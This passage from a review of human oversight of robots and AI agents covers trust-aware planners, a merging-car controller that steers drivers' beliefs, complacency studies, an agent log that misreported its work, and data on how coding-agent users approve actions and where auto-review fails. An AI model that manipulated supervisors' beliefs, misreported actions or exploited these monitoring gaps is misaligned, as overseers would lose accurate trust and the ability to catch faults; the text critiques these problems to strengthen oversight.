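People who do see a robot regularly keep revising their beliefs about it. Mun and colleagues built their BAIT controller, which drives the merging car described earlier, around this process. The controller represents a driver's belief about the car as a number $\phi$, from 0 (the car will push in) to 1 (it will give way). In the simulations, $\phi$ moves a quarter of the way each second towards the value suggested by the car's latest movement. A driver who starts undecided at 0.5 and sees the car hold back is at 0.63 after one second and 0.72 after two. The belief carries over to the next merge.

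The controller tries to steer this belief. At each moment it compares possible manoeuvres, excludes those that risk a collision or do too badly at the merge, and adds a cost for the belief that each of the others would produce:

$$C_{\text{belief}}=\beta\,C_{\text{infl}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

$$C_{\text{infl}}=0.8\,(1-H(\phi))^2+0.2\,\phi^2,\qquad C_{\text{trust}}=0.9\,H(\phi)^2+0.1\,(1-\phi)^2$$

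$H(\phi)$ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when $\phi=0.5$ and 0 when the driver is certain. For an undecided driver, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93. For a driver who is 90 per cent sure that the car will yield, these costs are 0.39 and 0.20. With $\beta=1$, the controller therefore incurs a lower cost when drivers can't tell what the car will do, and with $\beta=0$ it incurs a lower cost when they are sure the car will yield. The switching version alternates between these two settings.

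Besides their trust in each version of the car, the 30 drivers in the study rated how it felt to drive beside it. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Accommodating car | Switching car | Unpredictable car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate its next action | 6 | 4 | not reported |

Mun and colleagues present the switching car as a workable balance between influence and trust, because it merged about as well as the unpredictable car and drivers trusted it significantly more.

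The objection is that the controller shapes what drivers believe instead of informing them. Neither cost function compares $\phi$ with what the car is going to do, so even the trust setting rewards confident beliefs whether or not they are accurate. The switching rule makes this worse. One of its triggers is an estimate of $\phi$ above 0.7, so the car gives way less reliably once the driver has correctly learned to expect it. A supervised robot that followed this rule would make its supervisor's beliefs outdated just as they became accurate, and trust based on those beliefs could no longer match the robot's chance of doing what the supervisor expects.

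An honest alternative is a car that is predictably assertive. Mun and colleagues simulated one, and it did no better than the accommodating car. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn aggressive after being fairly certain for six seconds about what the car would do, whether they expected it to yield or to push in. That rule may explain the poor result. The study with human drivers didn't include the assertive car.

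### Automation surprises

Aviation has decades of experience with people whose understanding of a machine is out of date. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on pilot surveys, simulator studies and incident reports to study "automation surprises", in which the automatic flight system does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. They found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A trusted robot that takes an unannounced short cut meets all three conditions.

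Crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the cockpit displays, for example when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover. Similarly, a robot's supervisor may have a complete log of its routes and still learn about the short cut only when the robot turns up in the laboratory.

Automation surprises are common among airline pilots but seldom serious. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. Woods and Sarter attribute much of this safety record to the pilots' expertise and to the fact that an accident usually requires several things to go wrong together. A supervisor who has seldom watched a robot lately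 may have less expertise to draw on.

Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice or engine trouble makes an aircraft's lift uneven, the automatic system may correct for it silently until it nears its limit. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. A delivery robot could do the same by rerouting around blocked corridors as they accumulate. Every delivery would succeed until no route was left, and the supervisor would then have to deal with a problem they had never heard about.

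Woods and Sarter compare this with a good human team, in which the person at the controls would mention that the job was getting harder. They recommend feedback that shows what has changed and what will happen next, and that lets people see at a glance whether anything is abnormal. They also warn against alarms that go off too often or at a fixed threshold, which is often reached too early or too late. A robot could report a rising number of detours well before it gets stuck.

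### Explaining before or after

Explaining a deviation can keep the supervisor's picture of the robot up to date, but its effect on trust depends on the situation. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to a supply drop. In a training run, the robot kept to the planned route over a bridge. In the real mission, it turned off early, at a point where participants couldn't see the river. It told half of them that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and said nothing to the others. Some in each group then learned that the new route had saved two minutes, while the rest learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

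Trust fell when the robot turned silently and stayed stable when it explained the turn. Just after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was still 0.8 points after they learned the outcome. As in the block experiment, people judged the robot largely by its results. Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, a larger effect than the explanation had. The benefit of the explanation didn't depend significantly on the outcome, and success restored much of the trust that the silent robot had lost.

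For the people whose mission failed, the explanation was wrong, because the riverbed hadn't fully dried up. It still protected their trust because they couldn't check it at the time. Even at the end, they didn't rate the robot significantly lower than other people rated the silent robot that succeeded ($p=0.14$, with about 20 people in each group). So stable trust after an explanation isn't evidence that the explanation is true. A robot should support its explanation with something the supervisor can verify, such as a photograph of the open door.

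The messages didn't increase reported workload or make people worse at their other task, which was to count barrels that might hide bombs. But there were only four messages per run, far fewer than a supervisor would get from a robot that explained every delivery. Routine updates in the training run had no effect on trust, which is a reason to save messages for deviations. (Only the explaining robot spoke, so some of its advantage might come from having a voice, although its voice made no difference in training.)

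An explanation helped less at first in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to give immediate help. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time if the robot did. A refusal may do more damage than an unexpected turn because the person has asked for something and not received it.

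Kox and colleagues cite a study of automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust more when given before an event than after it. A stronger reason for a robot to explain first is that its supervisor can still say no. Kox and colleagues suggest that the robot ask permission before doing something unplanned, or that the team agree in advance on the conditions under which it may act alone. Agreeing in advance suits busy supervisors because, as Woods and Sarter found, unusual situations require the most communication just when people have the least attention to spare.

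Explaining a robot's behaviour in advance can also change how much people watch it. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) measured trust partly by how willing supervisors were to get on with their own task while a robot worked. On that measure, explaining the robot's expected behaviour helped to counteract the effect of its novelty. An accurate explanation frees the supervisor's time, but a wrong one may lead them to stop watching the robot just when they need to.

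To explain in advance, the robot has to predict what will surprise the person. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives a simple method for home robots. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the person expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it before carrying it out, then adds it to the list so that it doesn't explain the same step again. The explanation gives the circumstances that led to the action and, where necessary, those that led to the larger task. A robot that opens the dishwasher, for instance, might also have to explain that it is putting away a used cup.

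This list is a partial copy of the human's model, and it can go out of date too. If the robot explains the short route while the supervisor is on the phone, it will treat the route as expected from then on, even though the supervisor still doesn't know about it. A designer can avoid this by having the robot add an action only after the supervisor has acknowledged it, and keep a separate list for each supervisor.

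Explaining an action afterwards doesn't interrupt the supervisor, but it can't prevent harm, and it may improve the supervisor's feelings about the robot more than their belief in its reliability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a robot's expressions made people feel better about working with it but only partly restored that belief. Ninety per cent were willing to let it try again after one failure, and 63 per cent after two. The study suggests that a robot switch to asking for confirmation after repeated errors. A designer could apply a similar rule to surprises by requiring a robot that has surprised its supervisor twice to explain before it acts.

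### Summaries and samples

A robot that makes 60 short trips in every 100 deliveries could also send its supervisor a periodic summary, or replay a few of those trips for them. The times in the table below assume it takes 20 seconds to read an explanation, 2 minutes to read a summary and 1 minute to watch a replay of one trip. The experiments described above didn't test summaries or replays, so their effects on trust are predictions.

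| Method | Supervisor's time per 100 deliveries | Effect on trust | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain before each short trip | 20 minutes | Can prevent a fall | The supervisor approves explanations that are plainly wrong |
| Explain after each short trip | 20 minutes | May fall first, then recover | The supervisor hears about deviations from other people first |
| One summary | 2 minutes | Probably falls when the short trips first appear | The supervisor can't say which route the robot will take next |
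| Five replays chosen at random | 5 minutes | Depends on what the replays show | Problems come to light that no replay has shown |

A summary takes very little time and corrects the largest error. If the supervisor in the example reads that the last ten deliveries all used a route that isn't on their map, their belief that the robot follows the map drops from 75 per cent to zero. But the summary doesn't show whether the route is permitted, so they still think there is a 37 per cent chance that the robot broke a rule.

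Replays can help with that. Suppose a robot that breaks rules would visibly do so on half of its short trips. Each replay without a violation then halves the odds that the robot breaks rules, and after five of them the probability is below 2 per cent. If it would visibly break a rule on only one trip in twenty, five clean replays lower the probability only to 31 per cent. A small sample can reveal habits but is likely to miss rare violations, so a designer should have software check every trip for the serious ones. Software should also choose the replays, because a robot that picked its own could leave out the trips its supervisor most needs to see.

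A sensible approach would be to explain a new route before the robot first uses it, then send regular summaries that begin with what has changed, along with a few random replays. The designer can test whether this works by occasionally asking the supervisor to predict the robot's next route. Supervisors who often get this wrong have an outdated model of the robot, even if they say they trust it a lot.

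## Testing with people: costs, trust and missed faults

A supervisor who can predict the robot's next route may still miss something the robot does wrong on the way. To check for this, a designer has to let people supervise a robot that sometimes fails. The main experiment on trust-aware planning didn't do this, but it did measure costs and trust, and its weaknesses show what a better test would need.

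### Four robots, ten rounds

Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people, nearly all computer science and engineering students at one university. Each person supervised one of four versions of the robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could either watch the robot step by step, which took about three minutes, or label images for extra points. They then answered the trust questionnaire, and their trust score determined the robot's next errand.

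| Version of the robot | People at the start | People analysed | Average trust after the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware: expected plan at the two lower trust levels, cheapest plan at the two higher ones | 24 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Always the expected plan | 18 | 10 | not reported |
| Expected or cheapest plan at random | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Always the cheapest plan | 17 | 13 | 0.39 |

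The paper doesn't state how many people it analysed, but its statistics imply the numbers in the table. When the same people rate their trust twice, the t value divided by the effect size is the square root of the number of people. For the trust-aware robot, this gives $(3.55/0.84)^2\approx18$. The same calculation gives 10, 11 and 13 for the other groups, and the degrees of freedom in the paper's other tests are consistent with these numbers.

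Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded the missing 27 people because they had watched three rounds or fewer, which was too little to respond to the robot's behaviour. This is sensible for studying how people react to what they see, but a trust-aware robot is designed for supervisors who seldom watch, and the exclusion removed the people who relied on the robot most. The exclusion removed 44 per cent of the group with the always-expected robot and only 25 per cent of the trust-aware group. If the excluded people were more trusting than average, the comparison between these two robots favours the trust-aware one. The size of this bias is hard to guess because trust and watching were only weakly related.

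The points scheme had a similar problem. Both of the robot's plans always reached the goal unless somebody stopped it, so participants would earn the most by never watching. Someone who labelled images in all ten rounds would earn 2,000 points (100 per round for the robot's success and 100 for the labelling), enough for the maximum bonus of $2 under the instructions participants saw, but Zahedi and Sreedharan would then have excluded them. Someone who watched all ten rounds without interfering would earn 1,000 points, and 50 fewer for each round in which they stopped the robot.

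The experiment therefore couldn't show any harm from reduced oversight, because there was nothing for a supervisor to catch.

### The difference in cost

Zahedi and Sreedharan added the cost of the robot's plans to the minutes people spent watching. Over ten rounds, this total averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always behaved as expected. They report a t value of 9.63 for the difference, which would make it highly significant.

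That value doesn't follow from the printed standard deviations of 41 and 4,045. With groups of 18 and 10 people, these standard deviations give a t of about 3.2, or 2.4 if the test allows for the groups' unequal spread. Zahedi's dissertation repeats the figures without correction.

The mistake is probably in the larger standard deviation and not in the t value. The most expensive plan costs 500, so ten rounds can't cost more than 5,000, plus about 30 minutes of watching. Ten totals within that range can't have a standard deviation above about 2,650. If 4,045 is instead the square root of the summed squared deviations, before division by the number of people minus one, the real standard deviation is $4045/\sqrt{9}\approx1348$. This gives

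$$t=\frac{3170-156}{\sqrt{\dfrac{9\times1348^2+17\times41^2}{26}\left(\dfrac{1}{10}+\dfrac{1}{18}\right)}}\approx9.63$$

which is exactly the reported value. So the difference in cost is probably as clear as Zahedi and Sreedharan say, although a reader can't tell that from the printed figures.

The size of the difference depends mostly on the errand for the highest trust level, where the expected route costs 500 and the cheapest 19. People who came to trust the always-expected robot kept giving it this errand, and its average cost of 3,170 equals about six rounds of it. On the other three errands, the expected plans cost 8, 12 and 17, and the cheapest 6, 6 and 8. A designer whose maps look like those three should expect to save between a quarter and a half of the robot's effort, instead of the 95 per cent saved in the experiment.

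The robot that always chooses the lowest-cost plan never takes the 500-unit route either. Zahedi and Sreedharan don't report a test of its cost against the trust-aware robot's, so the experiment gives no evidence that modelling trust lowered costs compared with ignoring it. Their cost measure, as they describe it, has no penalty for a task that the supervisor stops, unlike the planner's cost function, so a robot that people stopped after three steps would have a low measured cost.

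### The difference in trust

By the last round, people trusted the trust-aware robot more than the random one ($p=0.032$) and much more than the always-cheapest one ($p=0.0008$), both in one-sided tests. There is weaker evidence that trust in the trust-aware robot grew faster than trust in the always-cheapest one, because the difference was significant only after the researchers removed one outlier ($p=0.096$ before, $p=0.043$ after).

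Trust grew with the always-expected robot too, and the difference in growth between it and the trust-aware robot was not significant ($p=0.149$). Zahedi and Sreedharan infer from this that the two robots build trust about equally well. However, the effect sizes for growth were 1.59 with the always-expected robot and 0.84 with the trust-aware one. With only 10 and 18 people, the results are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the trust-aware robot to 1.4 in favour of the always-expected one.

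To show that two robots earn similar trust, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin set in advance, such as the one Zahedi used to test whether people followed advice on monitoring. They also need many more people, because a comparison between groups of 10 and 18 people will miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations more than half the time.

Faster growth in trust would not necessarily be good. It did no harm in this experiment because the robot always reached its goal, but it could be dangerous with a robot that fails once in fifty deliveries.

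### Watching a machine that seldom changes

Aviation researchers began running experiments on this problem in the early 1990s. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

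After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those monitoring one with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, this difference disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently with both systems.

Both results matter for testing a robot. A participant with nothing else to do may supervise much better than the same person would at work. A short test can also end before complacency develops. Over ten rounds, participants watched Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot for at most half an hour, and most watched for less. A robot that first builds a faultless record by conforming to expectations gives its supervisor the same steady experience that made people inattentive in the simulator.

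The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Even after training and instructions, people can still follow a machine's faulty advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. A designer therefore can't dismiss a bad test result by promising to train the supervisors.

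A failure may not make people more careful afterwards. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself on a motorway, and drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers watched the road more as soon as a failure started, and less as soon as it ended. Their trust fell at once and then recovered fully. Whether the failures came early or late in the drive made no difference to trust.

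These drivers responded well to a fault they could see and feel, but it gave them no lasting protection against one they couldn't.

Researchers have done less work on repeated use over several days. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies with 45 people in total. Each person made five 25-minute drives through a city, with a day or two between drives. The car steered and braked by itself, but the driver had to supervise it. It tracked the driver's gaze and gave a warning if the driver looked away for five seconds. Participants eventually faced a failure in which the car didn't respond properly to the traffic, while the display still showed the system as active and gave no warning.

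In one of the studies, the car also occasionally reached known limits and alerted the driver to take over four seconds before it disengaged. These takeover requests helped keep drivers' trust in line with the car's abilities, kept drivers monitoring, and improved their interventions. Nkusi and colleagues still call the number of critical responses to the failures alarming, given that the car was monitoring the drivers' attention. The effect of the requests was measured by comparing two separate studies, not randomly assigned groups, so differences between the participants could explain some of the apparent benefit.

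If the benefit is real, a robot that sometimes admits it can't do an errand may keep its supervisor more alert than a robot with a perfect record. The planner's model of trust doesn't include this effect. The study also suggests that tracking where people look is not enough to measure oversight, because a driver can face the road without noticing what the car is doing.

### Following a robot that has just failed

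People sometimes keep relying on a robot even after seeing it fail. In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), researchers simulated a building fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each participant to a conference room. It took some participants straight there, but with others it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the participant sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

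When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, through a doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost.

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, an account by the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, reports 42 volunteers in total, including those in follow-up variants. In one variant the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participants that it had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

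The researchers had expected people to reject a robot that had performed badly, as participants had in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Some participants may also have doubted that a university would put them in real danger, in which case following the robot was a reasonable way to finish the experiment. That possibility makes it hard to say how many people would follow it in a real fire.

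Still, the result is a problem for any safety argument that relies on people losing trust after an error. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. A test should therefore record what people do when a wrong decision matters, even if their questionnaire answers suggest they have become wary.

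### Checking without catching

The evacuation robot's mistakes were easy to see. The closest recent counterpart to a robot that fails without obvious signs is an AI agent that writes faulty software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

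The tasks came in two rounds, each with one task of every kind. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

| What people did about the silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
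| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect (including two found in other ways) | 10 | 18 |

People made extra checks in 92 per cent of these tasks but fixed only 39 per cent of the defects. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

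People also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

The monitoring probability $\omega(i)$ measures only whether a supervisor watches, but a supervisor who watches can still miss faults. In the earlier deterrence example, checking a quarter of tasks was enough to keep a robot on the safe plan if the checks missed nothing. People in this study recognised about 45 per cent of the silent defects, so a supervisor with the same detection rate would have to check $25/0.45\approx56$ per cent of tasks.

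A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people. But it fits the behavior of the drivers who stopped watching the road as soon as their car stopped swerving.

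The improvement in the second round also needs careful interpretation. One participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap", so they checked more thoroughly. People at work don't usually expect traps, so the first-round figure of 28 per cent may be closer to normal behaviour than the second-round figure of 51 per cent.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In one task, the agent had to add a pizza to an online order. Its log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study with 12 people, the display helped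 them find errors faster (an effect size of 0.65) but had little effect on their accuracy (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study was so small, but a company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether the coffee robot can safely use the 6-unit route when nobody is watching. It has already tested the route and now has to test how the arrangement affects the supervisors.

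It needs at least four groups, with people assigned at random:

| What the robot does | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Always takes the expected route | A baseline for costs and for faults caught |
| Takes the short route from the eleventh delivery on, whatever the supervisor's trust | Shows whether estimating trust is any better than a fixed rule |
| Takes the short route when trust is high, without announcing it | Shows the effect of the trust-aware planner alone |
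| Does the same, but with an explanation in advance, regular summaries and random checks | Shows whether these safeguards preserve oversight |

The table-clearing experiments had no group with a fixed rule. All four groups should get the same errands at every trust level, so that a single 500-unit route can't determine the result.

Five sessions of ten deliveries, spread over two weeks, would give each person 50 deliveries. At three minutes per delivery, a session would last half an hour, which was long enough for complacency to appear in the flight simulator. People should have other paid work to do in the meantime.

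The payments have to make watching worthwhile. Under Zahedi and Sreedharan's points scheme, they do so only if the robot fails more than 40 per cent of the time. The company could pay 20 points for the other work instead of 100, and deduct 400 for a missed fault instead of 200. If a fraction $q$ of deliveries go wrong, someone who doesn't watch earns $120-500q$ on average, and someone who watches and catches every fault earns $100-50q$. Watching is better when $q$ is above 4.4 per cent. Four planted faults in 50 deliveries give a rate of 8 per cent, which is above that threshold.

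Three of the four faults should be silent, meaning that the coffee arrives but something else has gone wrong. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In a *slip*, the robot attempts the right action but fails to carry it out, for example by pushing a bottle it should have picked up. In a *lapse*, it freezes. In a *mistake*, it completes a different task, such as throwing away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle. Slips and lapses tend to be obvious because the coffee doesn't come. For a silent fault, the robot might deliver the coffee but cross a mock laboratory that is off limits, leave a fire door open, or report that it checked the cup's lid when it didn't.

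The first silent fault should come in the first session, before any robot has changed its route. The second should come in the third session, and the visible fault in the fourth. The last silent fault should come in the fifth, after a run of clean deliveries, to test whether any alertness has lasted. Participants should learn the results only at the end, so that the score doesn't reveal the faults. Some faults will be much harder to spot than others, so each should appear equally often in each group and at each position. Success rates for Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, which their pilot hadn't revealed.

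The company should write down the results that would stop deployment before it collects any data.

| Measure | How to take it | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Share of people who stop or report the silent fault in the third session | The data can't rule out a fall larger than an agreed limit, compared with the always-expected robot |
| Time to notice | Minutes from the start of a fault to the first report, with people who never notice kept in the analysis | Half of the people notice too late to prevent the harm |
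| Calibration of trust | A person's estimate of the chance that the next delivery will follow the rules, minus the real share that do | Estimates are too high on average, and the gap grows from session to session |
| Costs | The robot's effort, missed deliveries and the supervisor's time, each recorded separately | The saving disappears once all three are included |

For each missed fault, the company should also record whether the person didn't look, looked at the wrong thing, or saw the evidence and misread it. More frequent checks help only when the person didn't look.

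The calibration measure applies Zahedi's definition of appropriate trust, with the rules as the contract. The company should also look at individual gaps, because the average score can be perfect even when some people trust the robot far too much and others far too little.

The limit for faults caught can come from what the short route saves. In the repeated coffee delivery, the trust-aware policy saves 2.2 units per delivery. If a fault occurs in a fraction $q$ of deliveries and does harm $H$ unless someone catches it, a fall of $\Delta$ in the share caught adds $q\,\Delta\,H$ to the average harm. The saving is gone when

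$$\Delta=\frac{2.2}{q\,H}$$

With faults in 1 per cent of deliveries and a harm of 1,000, the limit is a fall of 22 percentage points. If about half the people in each group catch the fault, the company needs roughly 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out such a fall, using a one-sided 5 per cent test. The limit should be stricter if the people at risk don't share in the saving. A limit of 10 points would require about 310 people per group.

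A small pilot is still worthwhile because its results could be reason enough to stop a deployment, though not to approve one. If 10 of 20 people caught the fault with the always-expected robot and only 2 of 20 did with the trust-aware one, chance would be an unlikely explanation ($p\approx0.014$). If the numbers were 10 and 9, the true difference in detection rates could still be 30 percentage points or more.

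Two other results should stop deployment whatever the averages are. One is an unplanned violation by the robot while nobody is watching, because it means the company doesn't understand the planner it is testing. The other is a favourable result that holds only after the analysts exclude people who rarely watched.

For a harm of 10,000, the limit falls to 2.2 percentage points, and the test would need about 6,400 people per group. A company is unlikely to run a test that large for a coffee robot, so it should keep the robot off any route where a single failure could do that much harm, unless a person approves the trip first.

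## Watching what happens to oversight in use

Even a two-week test can't show how people will supervise a system after several months. Records of products in daily use cover longer periods and many more people, but they lack random assignment and seldom show which faults people missed. Two useful sources of these records are AI coding agents and cars that steer themselves while a driver watches.

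### From approving actions to interrupting them

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve its commands and its changes to files. Users could turn on automatic approval for everything, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

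Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The averages also don't show whether individuals changed their behavior or whether the more cautious ones used the agent less. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may only have been changing a default setting they disliked.

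Harder tasks could even hide a decline in watching. The interruption rate is roughly the chance that the user is watching multiplied by the chance that a watching user finds a reason to step in. Someone who watches 80 per cent of turns and finds a reason to step in on one in 16 of those interrupts 5 per cent of all turns. If they later watch only 45 per cent of turns, but harder tasks give them a reason to step in on one in five of those, they interrupt 9 per cent of all turns. The data therefore show that the kind of oversight changed, but not whether the amount of oversight fell.

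Many interruptions are also unrelated to safety. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help.

Independent data show a flatter trend. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20 to over 50 per cent in eight months. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because *SWE-chat* looked at change from month to month, not at change as each user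 gained experience.

Developers objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts, whether the agent wrote almost all of the code or they wrote it together. But code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for code they wrote together. Reduced oversight isn't the only possible cause, because developers may delegate different kinds of project. An operator who counted only objections would have missed the difference in security flaws.

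### What an approval is worth

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how well people check, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

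The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew that they were in a study, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also announcing auto mode, which replaces the prompts with a separate AI model that checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

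People who give up prompts like these lose little protection, but someone who reads every prompt carefully may lose more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checking model missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and warns against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study would still have got through.

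OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode, in which a separate agent approves actions instead of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Once such a mode is the default, the number of actions that run without human approval no longer indicates how much people trust the agent.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may be harmless ones that users just didn't like, but the difference still suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. A delivery robot should therefore ask once about a new route rather than at every door.

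People who carefully check an agent's results may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant. An action can do harm without leaving a trace in the code, for example if the agent reads a password file.

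Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions less carefully. Fifty-seven per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20 per cent logged or audited its actions. These are self-reports, so the developers may watch their agents less than they say.

### Drivers over several weeks

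In a partly automated car, the driver supervises the automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' behaviour changes over a month.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) included ten people who drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. Drivers counted as disengaged if they handled a phone or other electronics, or took their hands off the wheel. When they first got their cars, automation made little or no difference to how often they were disengaged, according to ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel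 with Pilot Assist as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The 12-fold figure probably overstates the loss of attention, because someone with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

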